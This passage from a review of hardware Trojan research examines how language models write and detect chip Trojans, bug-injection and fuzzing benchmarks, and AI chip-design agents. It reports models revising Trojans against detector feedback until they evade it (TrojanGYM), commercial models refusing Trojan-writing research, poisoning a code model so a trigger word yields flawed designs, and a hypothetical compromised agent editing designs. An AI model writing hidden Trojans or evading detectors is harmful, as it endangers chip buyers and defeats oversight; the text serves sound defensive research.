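Bhandari and colleagues published SENTAUR, the system used to repair AES-T800, in July 2024. The user supplies a design and its specification and chooses a class of trigger and a class of payload, and a language model writes the RTL code. The researchers started from Trust-Hub Trojans, aimed for versions that survive synthesis, and ran infected designs on a Xilinx field-programmable chip. According to *TrojanGYM*, SENTAUR produces benchmarks quickly but does not use detectors' results to guide what it writes.

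Three later systems have more detailed documentation. *Unleashing GHOST* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) compared three models at writing Trojans. TrojanGYM (2026) added a detector to the process. *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) based each Trojan on an entry in a public catalogue of design weaknesses.

| | GHOST | *TrojanGYM* | CITADEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3 | GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3, Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
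| Host circuits | memory controller, serial port, AES | the same three and a RISC-V processor | two memory designs, AES, a MIPS processor, a small system-on-chip |
| Does it compile? | checked | checked | checked |
| Does the host still work normally? | checked with the host's own tests | checked with tests for each host | checked with up to 100,000 random inputs |
| Does the Trojan fire? | checked with hand-written tests | no check described | checked with hand-written tests |
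| Does it survive synthesis? | checked | no check described | checked |
| Detector | HW2VEC as its developers released it | a retrained version of GNN4TJ | none |

GHOST and TrojanGYM both use AES and a serial port as hosts, the same two used in half of Trust-Hub. The hosts are also small. In GHOST, the AES design has 768 lines of code, the serial port has 430 and the memory controller has 52.

### What GHOST produced

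For each of the three hosts, Faruque and colleagues asked each model for one Trojan that changes the circuit's function, one that leaks data and one that denies service. The table shows how many of the 27 attempts passed each check.

| Stage | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| The code compiled | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| The host still worked normally | 8 | 7 | 6 | 21 |
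| The Trojan fired in simulation | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| The Trojan still worked after synthesis | 8 | 5 | 1 | 14 |

Llama's failures included wrong variable names, registers without a starting value, and triggers that no input could satisfy. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are out of date. The 14 finished designs still matter because other researchers have reused them.

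These 14 are better tested than most of Trust-Hub, since the researchers saw each Trojan fire both before and after synthesis. But they are not well hidden. Four have a dedicated trigger input. The data-leaking AES Trojan, for example, adds an input named secret_trigger and an output named trojan_out, which would have counted against it in Krieg's audit. One serial-port Trojan fires whenever the port receives one particular byte, so a test that sends each of the 256 possible bytes once would expose it. The largest Trojan makes the memory controller 41% larger.

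The researchers then ran HW2VEC, a graph neural network related to GNN4TJ, with the weights its developers had published. It labelled nine designs clean and exceeded a four-hour limit on the five AES designs. The researchers reported that all 14 Trojans evaded it, but a buyer would be unlikely to conclude that a design was safe if the detector never finished.

The test also included no clean designs, so it doesn't show whether the detector was responding to the Trojans at all. If a detector gives every design in a test the same label, as the published GNN4TJ model did for Gohil and colleagues, its results are little evidence of how well any Trojan is hidden.

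### Returning the verdict to the model

In *TrojanGYM*, a model writes a Trojan into the host. The system compiles the result and runs the host's normal tests, and it returns any errors to the model for repair. It then passes the design to a detector. If the detector flags the design, the system sends the verdict and confidence scores back to the model, which tries again. The model gets up to four attempts, and the system keeps the designs that the detector labels clean.

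*LATENT* (2025) had already used a feedback loop to choose Trojans for analogue circuits, and *TrojanForge* had rewarded its insertion program for escaping a set of test inputs. TrojanGYM applies the idea to RTL code and a learned detector. Its attacker, unlike ATTRITION's, needs access to the detector.

The researchers tried four models on four hosts with four kinds of Trojan, or 64 combinations. On the first attempt, 12.5% of the designs evaded the detector, and by the fourth, 36% had. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 11 of its 16 combinations (68.75%), while each of the other three models succeeded in 25%. Claude's success rate on the first attempt was 12.5%, the same as the average, so nearly all of its advantage came from how it used the feedback. GPT-4 and Llama stopped improving after the second attempt.

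TrojanGYM describes the other 64% of the combinations as detections, but that figure includes about 40% of all combinations that, by the paper's own count, ended with a design that didn't compile or failed its normal tests. (In a few of these, the detector had caught an earlier, valid version.) The remaining 24% or so ended because the detector kept catching a valid design. For Claude, 11 designs evaded the detector, four were broken and one was caught. If we count only valid designs, Claude's evasion rate is 11 of 12, or about 92%, and the average for all four models is about 60%.

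Not testing the triggers, by contrast, may make the published evasion rates too high, because they may include Trojans that don't do anything. A Trojan that can never fire would still pass the compiler and the normal tests, and it might well be easier to hide, because the model doesn't have to make it work. In GHOST, the researchers couldn't fire the Trojan in six of the 21 designs that compiled and behaved normally.

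### Rebuilding the detector

*TrojanGYM* criticises GHOST for using the GNN4TJ detector without retraining it. The original GNN4TJ learned from 23 public designs, so *TrojanGYM* argues that the 0% detection rate measured how well the detector handles unfamiliar code more than how stealthy the Trojans were. It also notes that a 2026 paper on a system called SilentBite reported a much higher detection rate on the same designs using a graph neural network, but did not explain how that detector differed.

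Their replacement, Robust-GNN4TJ, reads the code with a simpler program that doesn't run out of time on large designs. They trained it on 884 clean designs from VeriGen, a public collection of Verilog code, and on 3,536 infected versions they made by running GHOST with GPT-4. A second version has four networks, each trained on one kind of Trojan, and flags a design if any of the four does.

| Detector | Found, of all 14 GHOST designs | Found, of the 10 that don't change the host's function |
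|---|---|---|
| Original GNN4TJ | 0 (5 ran out of time) | 0 |
| Robust-GNN4TJ, one network | 0 | 0 |
| Robust-GNN4TJ, four networks | 7 (50%) | 6 (60%) |

The abstract reports a rise from 0% to 60% on the "most challenging TrojanGYM-generated benchmarks", but the results table lists GHOST's 14 designs. The 60% also excludes the four Trojans that change the host's function, because the network's representations of infected and clean designs were almost inseparable for that kind.

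The results support only part of the criticism of GHOST. New software for reading the code fixed the time-outs, but the single network still found no Trojans, even after training on thousands from the generator that made the test set. Detection improved with the switch to four networks.

A detector that flags a design whenever any of four networks flags it will find more Trojans, but it will also raise more false alarms. If each network wrongly flagged 5% of clean designs, and their mistakes were independent, the four together would wrongly flag 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, so we can't rule out that the new detector finds more Trojans only because it flags more designs overall. Flagging designs by coin toss would also find seven of the 14 on average.

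### GPT-5 and the CITADEL set

The TrojanGYM researchers used GPT-4, released in 2023, because they found that GPT-5 refused to write a Trojan or insert one into a design. Thangellamudi and colleagues did get Trojans from GPT-5, but report that some other models blocked their research requests entirely. They also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, which often produced unstable logic or triggers that fired too easily. A benchmark made with a commercial model may therefore be impossible to reproduce a year later, so researchers need the finished files as well as the method. The GHOST and TrojanGYM groups have both published their files.

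CITADEL relies more on the user than GHOST does. GPT-5 ranks entries from the Common Weakness Enumeration, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of typical software and hardware flaws, by how well they fit the design. The user then picks an entry, such as registers that keep secrets after a reset, and the signal to attack. CITADEL does not allow new inputs, outputs or modules, so its Trojans lack the giveaways of GHOST's AES example.

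The researchers made 15 Trojans, three in each host, and all 15 passed every check. They don't report how many requests this took, so the result can't be compared with GPT-4's eight out of nine.

The evidence that the Trojans stay hidden is weaker than it looks. In the worked AES example, the trigger depends on 16 bits of the input and the key, plus conditions that normally hold when the circuit is idle. Random data would set it off about once in 65,536 blocks, or once per megabyte. If each of the 100,000 random test inputs had started a new block, the trigger would have fired about 1.5 times on average. The rarer Trust-Hub triggers are far harder to set off.

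Thangellamudi and colleagues also write that their Trojans "consistently evade existing detection methods", including GNN4TJ. They base this claim on the known limits of those methods and do not report running any detector.

### Asking a language model for the verdict

In December 2024, the same month as GHOST, the same four researchers tested language models as detectors. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 the 14 GHOST designs. Each model also received a list of suspicious patterns, such as unusual counters and rarely met conditions, which a language model had extracted from Trust-Hub. A Trojan counted as found if the model correctly identified either its trigger or its payload.

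All three models found all 14 Trojans. GPT-4o and Gemini raised no false alarms, but Llama reported four Trojans that didn't exist. The researchers compare these results with those of eleven earlier detectors, but those detectors were tested on different circuits. The only other detector in these two papers that ran on the same files, HW2VEC, found none of the Trojans.

Every design contained exactly one Trojan, so the false alarms are extra reports within infected designs, and the test can't measure how often a model would report a Trojan in a clean one. The researchers argue that the unchanged lines of code serve as clean examples, but a model that reports the strangest few lines in every file would do well on this set and badly for a buyer whose designs may be clean.

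The models were also much better at detecting a Trojan than at identifying which lines belonged to it. GPT-4o was correct on 98% of the lines it marked as part of a trigger, but on only 32% of those it marked as payload. Gemini's figures were 82% and 46%. GPT-4o named the right kind of Trojan in 10 of the 14 designs, and Gemini in 8. Checking a design with GPT-4o took about six seconds and cost less than a cent.

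Newer models have since replaced these, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a 2026 model as a detector. The next experiment shows how GPT-4o behaves on clean designs.

### Training a classifier on a model's internal representation

*TrojanLoC* (Weihua Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier on language models' internal representations of RTL code, without asking the models any questions. The researchers fed the code to models that other groups had adapted to Verilog. These models turn each word or symbol into a long list of numbers that reflects its context. The researchers averaged the lists over each module and over each line, compressed each average to 128 numbers, and trained a standard tree-based classifier on the results. To judge a line, the classifier also uses the lists for the neighbouring lines and the module.

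To train and test it, they needed far more Trojans than Trust-Hub has. They had GPT-4.1 write four Trojans for each of about 4,000 clean designs from VeriGen: one to change the function, one to leak data, one to deny service and one to degrade performance. This produced more than 17,000 infected designs, with every malicious line labelled. They used 80% of the files for training and the remaining 4,407 for testing.

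The table compares their best version with the baselines they ran on the same data. The last column, which isn't in the paper, is calculated from the published precision and recall and is approximate because those figures are rounded.

| Detector | Infected designs found | F1 | False alarms on clean designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every design infected | 100% | 0.89 | 100% |
| GNN4TJ | 20% | 0.31 | about 40% |
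| TrojanSAINT | 91% | 0.88 | more than half |
| GPT-4o-mini, asked directly | 85% | 0.91 | about 7% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 94% | 0.96 | about 4% |
| TrojanLoC | 99% | 0.99 | about 4% |

About 80% of the files are infected, so labelling every file infected would score 0.89, slightly better than TrojanSAINT. GNN4TJ flagged clean designs about twice as often as infected ones. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers retrained GNN4TJ, and its result suggests they probably didn't. GNN4TJ also couldn't process 14% of the designs, and 21% of the designs failed to synthesise into the netlists that TrojanSAINT needs.

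GPT-4o is the more serious comparison for TrojanLoC. Without training on this data, it had about the same false-alarm rate as TrojanLoC. TrojanLoC did better at catching infected designs, missing about 1% of them compared with GPT-4o's 6%. If one design in 1,000 were infected, only about 2% of either method's alarms would be correct.

TrojanLoC may also have had an easier test. Each clean design has four infected versions that share most of its code, and the researchers don't say whether they kept all five together when they split the files into training and test sets. If they split the files at random, about 99.8% of the test files had at least one other version of the same design in the training set. That kind of overlap greatly inflated classifier scores in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, though those classifiers work differently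 from TrojanLoC. GPT-4o's score doesn't depend on how the files were split.

A classifier could also learn to recognise GPT-4.1's edits, whether or not they are malicious, because GPT-4.1 edited every infected file and people wrote most of the clean ones. Robust-GNN4TJ, trained on GPT-4's Trojans, has the same weakness. The researchers could check for this by having the same language model make harmless changes to clean designs and counting how many the classifier flags, or by testing the classifier on Trojans that people wrote.

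When classifying individual lines, TrojanLoC reached an F1 of 0.89 on Trojan lines and 0.96 on clean ones. Without the neighbouring lines as context, its Trojan score was only 0.81. The scores of 0.89 and 0.96 can both be right only if roughly a quarter of the tested lines belonged to Trojans, which would make these Trojans very large compared with their hosts. In the 16 Trust-Hub netlists that Hang Xiao's group used, less than 1% of the gates belonged to Trojans. If misses and false alarms were equally common in TrojanLoC's test, it wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean lines. At the same error rates, in a design where 1% of the lines were malicious, fewer than one in five flagged lines would be part of the Trojan.

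### Memorised files and tell-tale names

Trust-Hub's files have been public for more than a decade, so a language model has very probably seen them in training, along with names such as Trojan_Trigger and documentation of where each Trojan is. The TrojanWhisper researchers avoided this by testing on the GHOST files, which they had put online after the models' training data ended. But the clean hosts came from GitHub, and a model that has memorized them has something close to a golden model. The researchers therefore had a language model rename the internal signals, add redundant logic and restructure the code, and checked by simulation that each design behaved the same. Gemini still found all 14 Trojans, GPT-4o and Llama found 12 each, and Llama's false alarms rose from four to six. This suggests that the models weren't only recalling the original files, but the rewriting didn't change the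 names of inputs and outputs. If the released AES design matches the printed one, it still had an output called trojan_out. In *TrojanLoC*, a script deleted comments about Trojans and replaced suspicious names before training, but the researchers don't give the scores without this step, so its effect is unknown. Nader Tehrani and colleagues went furthest, replacing every name in the netlists with the type of gate or a plain X for the small language model that did so much worse than their hand-written rules. The model's best F1, 0.688, was on the two types of Trojan that didn't come from Trust-Hub.

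## Planted Trojans and accidental bugs as measures of a detector's reliability

Shakya and colleagues wrote that "Defects can be modeled but intention cannot" when comparing Trojans with manufacturing defects. Accidental design bugs come from people rather than physics, as Trojans do, but like manufacturing defects, they are not chosen for their ability to escape a test. Engineers can therefore collect past bugs, count how often each type occurs and test a detector on a similar mixture. A record of past Trojans would be a much poorer guide, even if a public one existed, because an attacker can study the detector before choosing a Trojan.

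### Averages and worst cases

Suppose that flaws come in n types, and that a detector finds a share dᵢ of the flaws of type i. If type i makes up a share wᵢ of all accidental bugs, the chance that the detector finds a randomly chosen bug is

D(accidental) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

With a deliberate flaw, the attacker chooses the type. If the attacker knows the detector and can use any type in a set A, the chance of detection is

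D(deliberate) = the smallest dᵢ among the types in A

For example, a detector might find 95% of type 1 bugs, which make up 90% of all bugs, and 10% of type 2 bugs, which make up the rest. Overall, it would find 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 86.5%, of bugs. But an attacker would insert type 2 flaws, and the detector would find only 10% of those.

An attacker who knows less is caught more often. If the attacker has a 70% chance of picking type 2, the detection rate is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 35.5%. If type 2 requires access the attacker doesn't have, the rate is 95%, and the deliberate flaw is easier to find than the average bug.

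Developers who want a better average will make different improvements from those who want a better worst case. Raising the detection of type 1 from 95% to 99% lifts the average to 90.1% and leaves the worst case at 10%. Raising the detection of type 2 from 10% to 50% lifts the average about as much, to 90.5%, and also lifts the worst case to 50%. The choice of score can also reverse a purchasing decision. A buyer who compares averages would reject a second detector that finds 10% of type 1 and 95% of type 2, because its average is only 18.5%. But if the two detectors' misses are independent, using both would find 95.5% of each type.

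A detector's worst-case performance is harder to measure than its average. A random sample of past bugs is enough to estimate the average, and leaving out a rare type barely changes the result. Measuring the worst case requires a complete list of Trojan types, because an attacker may use the one that is missing. Shakya and colleagues' classification of Trojans is a list of this kind, but Trust-Hub has no circuits for many of the categories.

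The minimum also depends on how finely one divides the types. TARMAC, a test generator, found about 86% of random four-net Trojans but only about 25% of those that Gohil and colleagues chose with ATTRITION. Most classifications would put both sets in one type. If every flaw counts as its own type, the minimum is 0 for any detector that misses anything, so it is useless as a score. A developer who reports a worst case therefore has to say what the attacker could do and how hard the researchers searched. A formal guarantee for a whole class of Trojans, which HaTCh's designers aimed for, avoids the problem within that class.

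Small samples make a detector's lowest detection rate across flaw types look worse than it is. Suppose a detector finds 60% of the flaws in each of 20 types, and a researcher tests it on 15 flaws of each type. About 86% of the time, at least one type will have a measured detection rate of 40% or lower by chance.

### What breaks, and how anyone would know

*Encarsia* (Bölcskei, Solt and colleagues, 2025) studied 177 bugs in open-source processors that use RISC-V, a publicly documented instruction set (the list of commands a processor must carry out). The project page gives an example from the Ibex processor. A designer meant to keep unauthorised programs out of the debug registers but used a partial result of the access check instead of the final one, so programs could reach registers that should have been closed to them.

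A test that attempts every forbidden access would expose the Ibex bug. The bug adds no circuitry, since the designer only connected the wrong signal. A design with a planted Trojan, by contrast, usually follows its specification until the trigger fires. Haider and colleagues define the Trojan as redundant logic, meaning the design would still meet its specification without it. FANCI, which looks for inputs that almost never affect the output, would probably not flag the Ibex bug.

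Processor designers often look for accidental bugs with fuzzers, which generate random programs, run them on a simulation of the processor, and compare the results with those of a reference simulator that imitates the instruction set in software. The reference simulator is in effect a golden model. Anyone who buys a RISC-V processor has one, but the buyer of a custom encryption block usually doesn't. The reference simulator only covers behaviour that the instruction set defines, such as register values, so a Trojan that leaks a key through power consumption would pass the comparison even while active.

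Nobody knows how many accidental bugs a real processor contains, so the number a fuzzer finds doesn't show what share of them it caught. Solt, Ceesay-Seitz and Razavi reported that their fuzzer, Cascade, found 37 new bugs in five RISC-V processors. Bölcskei and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Cascade, argue that such counts are a poor way to compare fuzzers. Researchers test on different processors, and the easy bugs disappear first, so a later fuzzer may find fewer bugs even if it is better.

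Researchers can measure a detector's reliability with injected bugs because they know how many there are, where they are and what they do. Cascade found 40% of the bugs that Bölcskei's group injected. It also found 37 natural bugs in five processors. If those were 40% of the natural bugs in these processors, about 55 remained. This is a rough guess, since injected bugs may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

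### Injecting bugs modelled on real ones

According to the *Encarsia* page, all 177 bugs fit one of two patterns. In a *signal mix-up*, the designer uses the wrong signal in an assignment or expression, often because two signals have similar names. In a *broken conditional*, a condition gives the wrong result in some cases, for instance because the designer forgot an exception.

The perfect fit is not very surprising because the two patterns are so broad. Almost any error in a digital design comes down to a wrong signal or a wrong condition, and the researchers say any further pattern they added would be a subset of these two.

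The program that injects the bugs first converts the processor's code into the internal format of Yosys, the open-source synthesis program that Krieg also used. To create a mix-up, it picks two assignments at random and swaps their source signals, trimming or extending them if their widths differ. To break a conditional, it writes the logic as a table with one row per case, then deletes a row or loosens that row's condition. Bölcskei and colleagues used it to make around 1,000 bugs of each type per processor.

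Many such changes have no visible effect, so a formal tool has to prove that some program would make the altered processor behave differently from the original. Trust-Hub needed a check like this, since Krieg's solver could not find inputs that fired most of Trust-Hub's netlist triggers. The check may make the test easier, though, because bugs are dropped when their proofs take too long, and bugs that only long or unusual programs expose are probably the hardest to prove.

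The researchers tested three fuzzers on Rocket, a simpler processor, and BOOM, a more complex one that executes instructions out of order. DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz each found 41.67% of the bugs, and Cascade found 40%. In *HiFuzz*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) later ran the same three fuzzers and a new one of their own on 60 of the bugs, 15 of each type in each processor, with 24 hours per bug for each fuzzer. The last column of the table shows how many control-register states each fuzzer reached on Rocket in a day, a common measure of how thoroughly a fuzzer explores a design.

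| Fuzzer | Signal mix-ups found (of 30) | Broken conditionals found (of 30) | All (of 60) | Control-register states reached on Rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DifuzzRTL | 14 | 11 | 25 | 133,971 |
| ProcessorFuzz | 14 | 11 | 25 | 103,941 |
| Cascade | 17 | 9 | 26 | 740,329 |
| HiFuzz | 19 | 11 | 30 | 1,102,343 |

HiFuzz, which uses reinforcement learning to write its test programs, has the highest average, at 50%. But the five extra bugs it found compared with DifuzzRTL were all mix-ups. Each fuzzer found 11 of the 30 broken conditionals, or 37%, so switching from one to the other would not have changed an attacker's chance of hiding a broken conditional.

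The averages also depend on using equal numbers of each type. If 80% of real bugs were mix-ups, HiFuzz's expected detection rate would be 58%, and if 20% were, it would be 42%.

Coverage, the measure in the last column, was a poor guide to detection. On Rocket, HiFuzz reached about eight times as many control-register states as DifuzzRTL but found 12 of the 30 bugs, compared with DifuzzRTL's 10. Bölcskei and colleagues had similarly found that DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz each detected the same bugs with coverage feedback switched off as with it on.

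The differences between fuzzers are small enough for the software set-up to matter. Bölcskei and colleagues found that DifuzzRTL and ProcessorFuzz detected three bugs in the packaged environment published with the paper that they had repeatedly missed on the machines used for the paper. The researchers suspect that different versions of supporting programs caused the difference but could not confirm it. Three bugs out of 60 is five percentage points, and HiFuzz leads Cascade by four bugs.

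A study of ordinary software gives a reason not to treat these percentages as detection rates for natural bugs. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) compared eight software fuzzers on 16 programs, using more than 733,000 hours of processor time, and found that the median time to discovery was shorter for synthetic bugs than for natural ones. The natural bugs had been discovered recently and so had survived earlier testing, which would explain some of the gap. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for processors.

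### Thirty-one bugs in a competition chip

In *HardFails*, Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2019) tested how well people and formal verification tools find security bugs. They inserted bugs into PULPissimo, an open-source RISC-V system-on-chip (a processor with its memory and peripherals). The bugs were modelled on publicly catalogued vulnerabilities and on bugs that their industry colleagues had caught before a chip shipped.

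Fifty-four teams entered the associated competition, Hack@DAC 2018, seven from industry and 47 from universities. They practised remotely on a simpler chip for two months, and the eight-hour final used PULPissimo. Teams could use any method, but most read the code and ran simulations. One team tried an open-source formal tool and reported little success because the tool could not handle the whole chip and required expertise to use.

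The researchers then applied two widely used commercial formal techniques to the same chip. One checks whether a stated property always holds, and the other checks whether data can travel from one signal to another where it shouldn't. The table counts the results for the paper's list of 31 bugs, ten of which were "native", meaning already in the chip.

| Method | Inserted bugs found (of 21) | Native bugs found (of 10) | All (of 31) |
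|---|---|---|---|
| Teams, by inspection and simulation | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Formal tools | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Either | 16 | 10 | 26 |

The teams' 90% detection rate on native bugs is almost no evidence of skill, because those bugs are on the list only because participants discovered them. Any native bugs that everyone missed are still unknown, so a detection rate is meaningful only for the inserted bugs, where the teams found 48%. Since participants discovered every native bug on the list, the teams should have found all ten. The text of the paper does credit one team with the missing native bug, and with an inserted bug that the list marks as undetected, which would raise the teams' total to 21.

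The formal tools found 15 of the 31 bugs (48%), even though the researchers already knew each bug and could try to write a property aimed directly at it. They managed to write one for only 17 bugs. The tools found 15 of those, so they were good at checking a property once somebody had stated it. They also ran out of memory and crashed when the researchers tried to load the whole chip, so an engineer has to choose which parts to analyse.

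The detection rate varies by type here too. The formal tools found 67% of the bugs that deny service and 60% of those that give an attacker extra privileges, but only 17% of those that leak secrets, and they missed the one bug that allows code injection. An attacker who wants an encryption key is limited to the types that leak secrets, so the relevant figure for this attacker is 17% rather than the 48% average.

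The teams and the formal tools complemented each other. Eight bugs were found by both, eleven only by the teams and seven only by the formal tools. By contrast, all six bugs that the data-flow technique found were among the 15 that the property checker found.

Neither the teams nor the tools found the remaining five bugs, all of which were inserted. They include a cryptographic module that doesn't work, an insecure hash function and an AES key in unprotected memory. None of these three needs a rare trigger. According to Dessouky and colleagues, the teams missed the exposed key because they examined the RTL code without considering how the chip's built-in software would use it. That software decides where the key goes and which memory is protected, so the RTL code alone doesn't show whether the key is exposed.

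### Real bugs that hide better than Trojans

Some researchers keep the two kinds of flaw apart. Sturton (2017), in the slides *Exploitable Bugs in Hardware Designs*, calls vulnerable and malicious hardware "an orthogonal problem", and *The Quest to Build Trust Earlier in Digital Design* (2024) describes Trojans as the intentional complement of unintentional bugs. The two kinds differ clearly in what the designer intended, but much less clearly in how hard they are to find.

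Several public Trojans would fire quickly in ordinary tests, including GHOST's single-byte serial-port Trojan, the AES example from Thangellamudi and colleagues, and Trust-Hub's RS232-T1700. Dessouky and colleagues cite an estimate that diagnosing some software-exploitable bugs deep in a processor can require simulating trillions of clock cycles. Clock cycles are not equivalent to test inputs, but such a bug could easily be harder to reach by chance than any of these three Trojans.

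Accidental flaws can also stay hidden in products for years. *Fuzzilicon* (2025) reports two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the microcode (the low-level instructions inside the processor) of Intel's Goldmont design, introduced in 2016.

Not all accidental flaws produce wrong results either. Dessouky and colleagues found one in Ariane, another open-source RISC-V processor. Ariane raises a fault when a program tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, and also when the address has no memory behind it. The two faults take different numbers of clock cycles, so a program can time them and work out which addresses are in use. Earlier attacks used this kind of information to defeat a common protection that places data at random addresses. Every register has the correct value throughout, so a fuzzer that compares results with a reference simulator would miss the flaw, and the proof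 step in *Encarsia* would exclude it from the bug set. To find it in the code, an engineer would have to trace the timing through at least seven modules.

Wang and colleagues, summarising the case studies in *Encarsia*, say that missed bugs often need a particular input value, a rarely used feature, or a full buffer at the right moment. A bug that appears only when a register holds one particular value poses the same problem for a fuzzer as a Trojan trigger. The two still differ for the formula, because the bug's value is accidental, while an attacker would have chosen it after considering what the fuzzer tries.

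However, most accidental bugs don't help an attacker. Sturton counted 25 security-critical bugs among 185 patches and bug reports for the OR1200 processor (13.5%), and about 9% among recent published errata for AMD processors. Her slides also list a problem with Intel's SYSRET instruction as "Not a bug, but still a vulnerability".

### Deliberate flaws disguised as mistakes

An attacker could also deliberately make the kind of error that honest designers make by accident. The 21 bugs inserted in *HardFails* are harmless examples, planted on purpose and modelled on real mistakes. In one, the debug unit checks only 31 of a password's 32 bits. In another, a successful password check never resets, so the unit stays unlocked. Neither bug adds a comparator on rare nets, and a reviewer who found either would probably assume carelessness.

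The competition shows that some of these errors are hard to find even when people know the design contains planted bugs. No team is recorded as finding a fault that makes the bus logic ignore certain errors, although the property checker did find it. Dessouky and colleagues wrote an exploit to show that software could use this fault to disturb security-critical calculations. Most teams easily spotted a parameter called PULP_SEC where the code should have used PULP_SECURE. Its name suggested a security setting, and the teams had prioritized security-related parts of the chip.

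A Trojan disguised as a mistake has advantages for the attacker over an ordinary one. Detectors that search for unused or rarely active logic may miss it. If someone discovers the flaw, the attacker can call it an error, and the code alone won't prove otherwise. In the disputes over the ProASIC3 and the FM11RF08S card chip, the features undoubtedly existed, but outsiders still could not establish the makers' motives.

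Disguising a Trojan as an accidental bug also has drawbacks for the attacker. Anyone who finds a faulty password check can exploit it, whereas a Trojan with a secret 128-bit trigger is useful only to someone who knows the secret. Ordinary debugging may remove the flaw before the chip ships, or a colleague may fix it in the next version without suspecting an attack.

An attack can fall between these extremes by combining a Trojan with someone else's mistakes. CITADEL's Trojans follow entries in a catalogue of common design weaknesses but still have hidden triggers. Solt and Razavi's *Lost in Translation* showed that ordinary bugs in chip-design software can help hide a planted backdoor from people who inspect the code.

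Bug benchmarks are relevant to Trojan detection because the attacker's set A includes Trojans disguised as mistakes, which Trust-Hub, with its triggers and payloads, hardly represents. A fuzzer that misses half of a set of random mistakes will do no better, and probably worse, against an attacker who can run it on the same mistakes and then choose among them, because the lowest detection rate in a set can't exceed the average. This doesn't hold if the attacker can use only some of the types, and most mistakes are useless for an attack. If Sturton's 13.5% held for the 30 injected bugs that HiFuzz missed, about four would matter for security. An attacker would need only one of these, but it would also have to do what the attacker wants.

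### One tool on both kinds of flaw

No published study seems to test a fuzzer or a Trojan detector on comparable sets of accidental bugs and planted Trojans and report both scores. *Boosting the Bounds of Symbolic QED for Effective Pre-Silicon Verification* (2019), on a formal method for checking processors, may come closest, as it appears to cover both logic bugs and Trojans.

Some methods apply to both accidental bugs and Trojans. *Design for Assurance* chose verification tools that chip designers already know, with open-source versions where possible, and used them on Trust-Hub Trojans and on "don't care" Trojans, which act only in situations where the specification leaves the output open. Dessouky and colleagues report that information-flow tracking, which labels sensitive data and follows where it goes, has found both accidental timing leaks and Trojans that leak information. They warn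 that versions that work on individual gates scale badly, and that strict rules about what counts as a leak produce many false alarms.

A tool that detects both Trojans and accidental bugs may not detect them equally well. If it finds 90% of the Trojans and 40% of the bugs, the gap could arise because the Trojans came from Trust-Hub and the bugs had survived years of testing. To separate the effect of intent from the effect of difficulty, researchers would need to match the two sets, for example by using the same processor and choosing flaws that random programs expose equally often. They could then let an attacker with access to the tool choose new flaws of both kinds, and measure how much each detection rate falls.

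Much of the material for such a test already exists. The TrojanGYM researchers planted Trojans in a RISC-V processor, and the injected bugs from *Encarsia* are public. Someone could run the fuzzers on those Trojans after confirming that the triggers can fire and, if necessary, adapting the fuzzers to that processor. Running FANCI on the injected bugs would be just as informative. If FANCI flagged few of them, as seems likely, a buyer could not use its strong Trust-Hub results to judge how well it detects a flaw disguised as a mistake.

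## Testing detectors for chip designs written by AI

Chip companies have begun to let AI systems write design code, but there seems to be no published figure for the share of new RTL code that AI writes. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification*, which presents a 2026 industry survey, describes AI use as widespread but finds that few teams have integrated it into the full design flow. The survey counts older machine-learning methods as AI, so its figures don't isolate code-writing models.

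Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA, which dominate chip-design software, all launched or upgraded AI agents in 2026. According to ETN's Finnish report *Cadence tuo tekoälyagentit sirujen suunnitteluun*, Cadence's agents write RTL code, test programs and test plans, then run the tests and correct the errors they find. Nvidia, Qualcomm, Altera and Tenstorrent were running pilots. Synopsys told Tom's Hardware in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* that it had more than 50 customer engagements and planned general availability by the end of 2026.

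People and conventional software still check the work of AI agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026), an agent proposes a change and an established simulator or formal tool examines it. Synopsys says people still control the approval checkpoints. The claims that agents speed up design come from the vendors or their customers.

An agent from the start-up Verkor.io produced the layout of a complete RISC-V processor from a 219-word specification in 12 hours, Kundu reports in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*. Nobody had manufactured the processor yet, and the company had checked it only in simulation, against the reference simulator for the instruction set.

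### Three ways a flaw gets into the code

Flaws in chip designs written by AI probably come most often from ordinary mistakes, in which a model misreads the specification or writes faulty logic. Without feedback, four open models used in *RTLGuard* (Rezakhani, Azar and Kamali, 2026) solved between 32% and 57% of the problems on the first attempt in VerilogEval, a benchmark of 156 coding problems with test programs. Agents that run tests and revise their code do better, but their remaining mistakes are the ones those tests miss. *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation* (2025), a review, attributes unintentional vulnerabilities to the models' limited knowledge of hardware. One such vulnerability is a "dead state", which a controller can enter but not leave.

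The second source is a corrupted model. An attacker adds poisoned examples to the data a company uses to fine-tune its code model, and the model learns to write flawed code when a request contains a certain word. The engineer making the request doesn't know about the flaw.

The third is deliberate insertion, where someone asks a model to hide a Trojan in a design, as researchers did with GHOST, TrojanGYM and CITADEL. Another AI system could also insert one. Synopsys's platform lets customers run their own agents beside the company's, so a compromised agent might edit a design that a trustworthy one had written. This scenario is hypothetical and has not been tested.

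The attackers in the second and third sources have different powers. An attacker who corrupts training data must choose the flaw months in advance, without seeing the design it will end up in, while one who inserts a flaw into a finished design can study that design, run detectors on it and try again.

### What researchers have done with corrupted models

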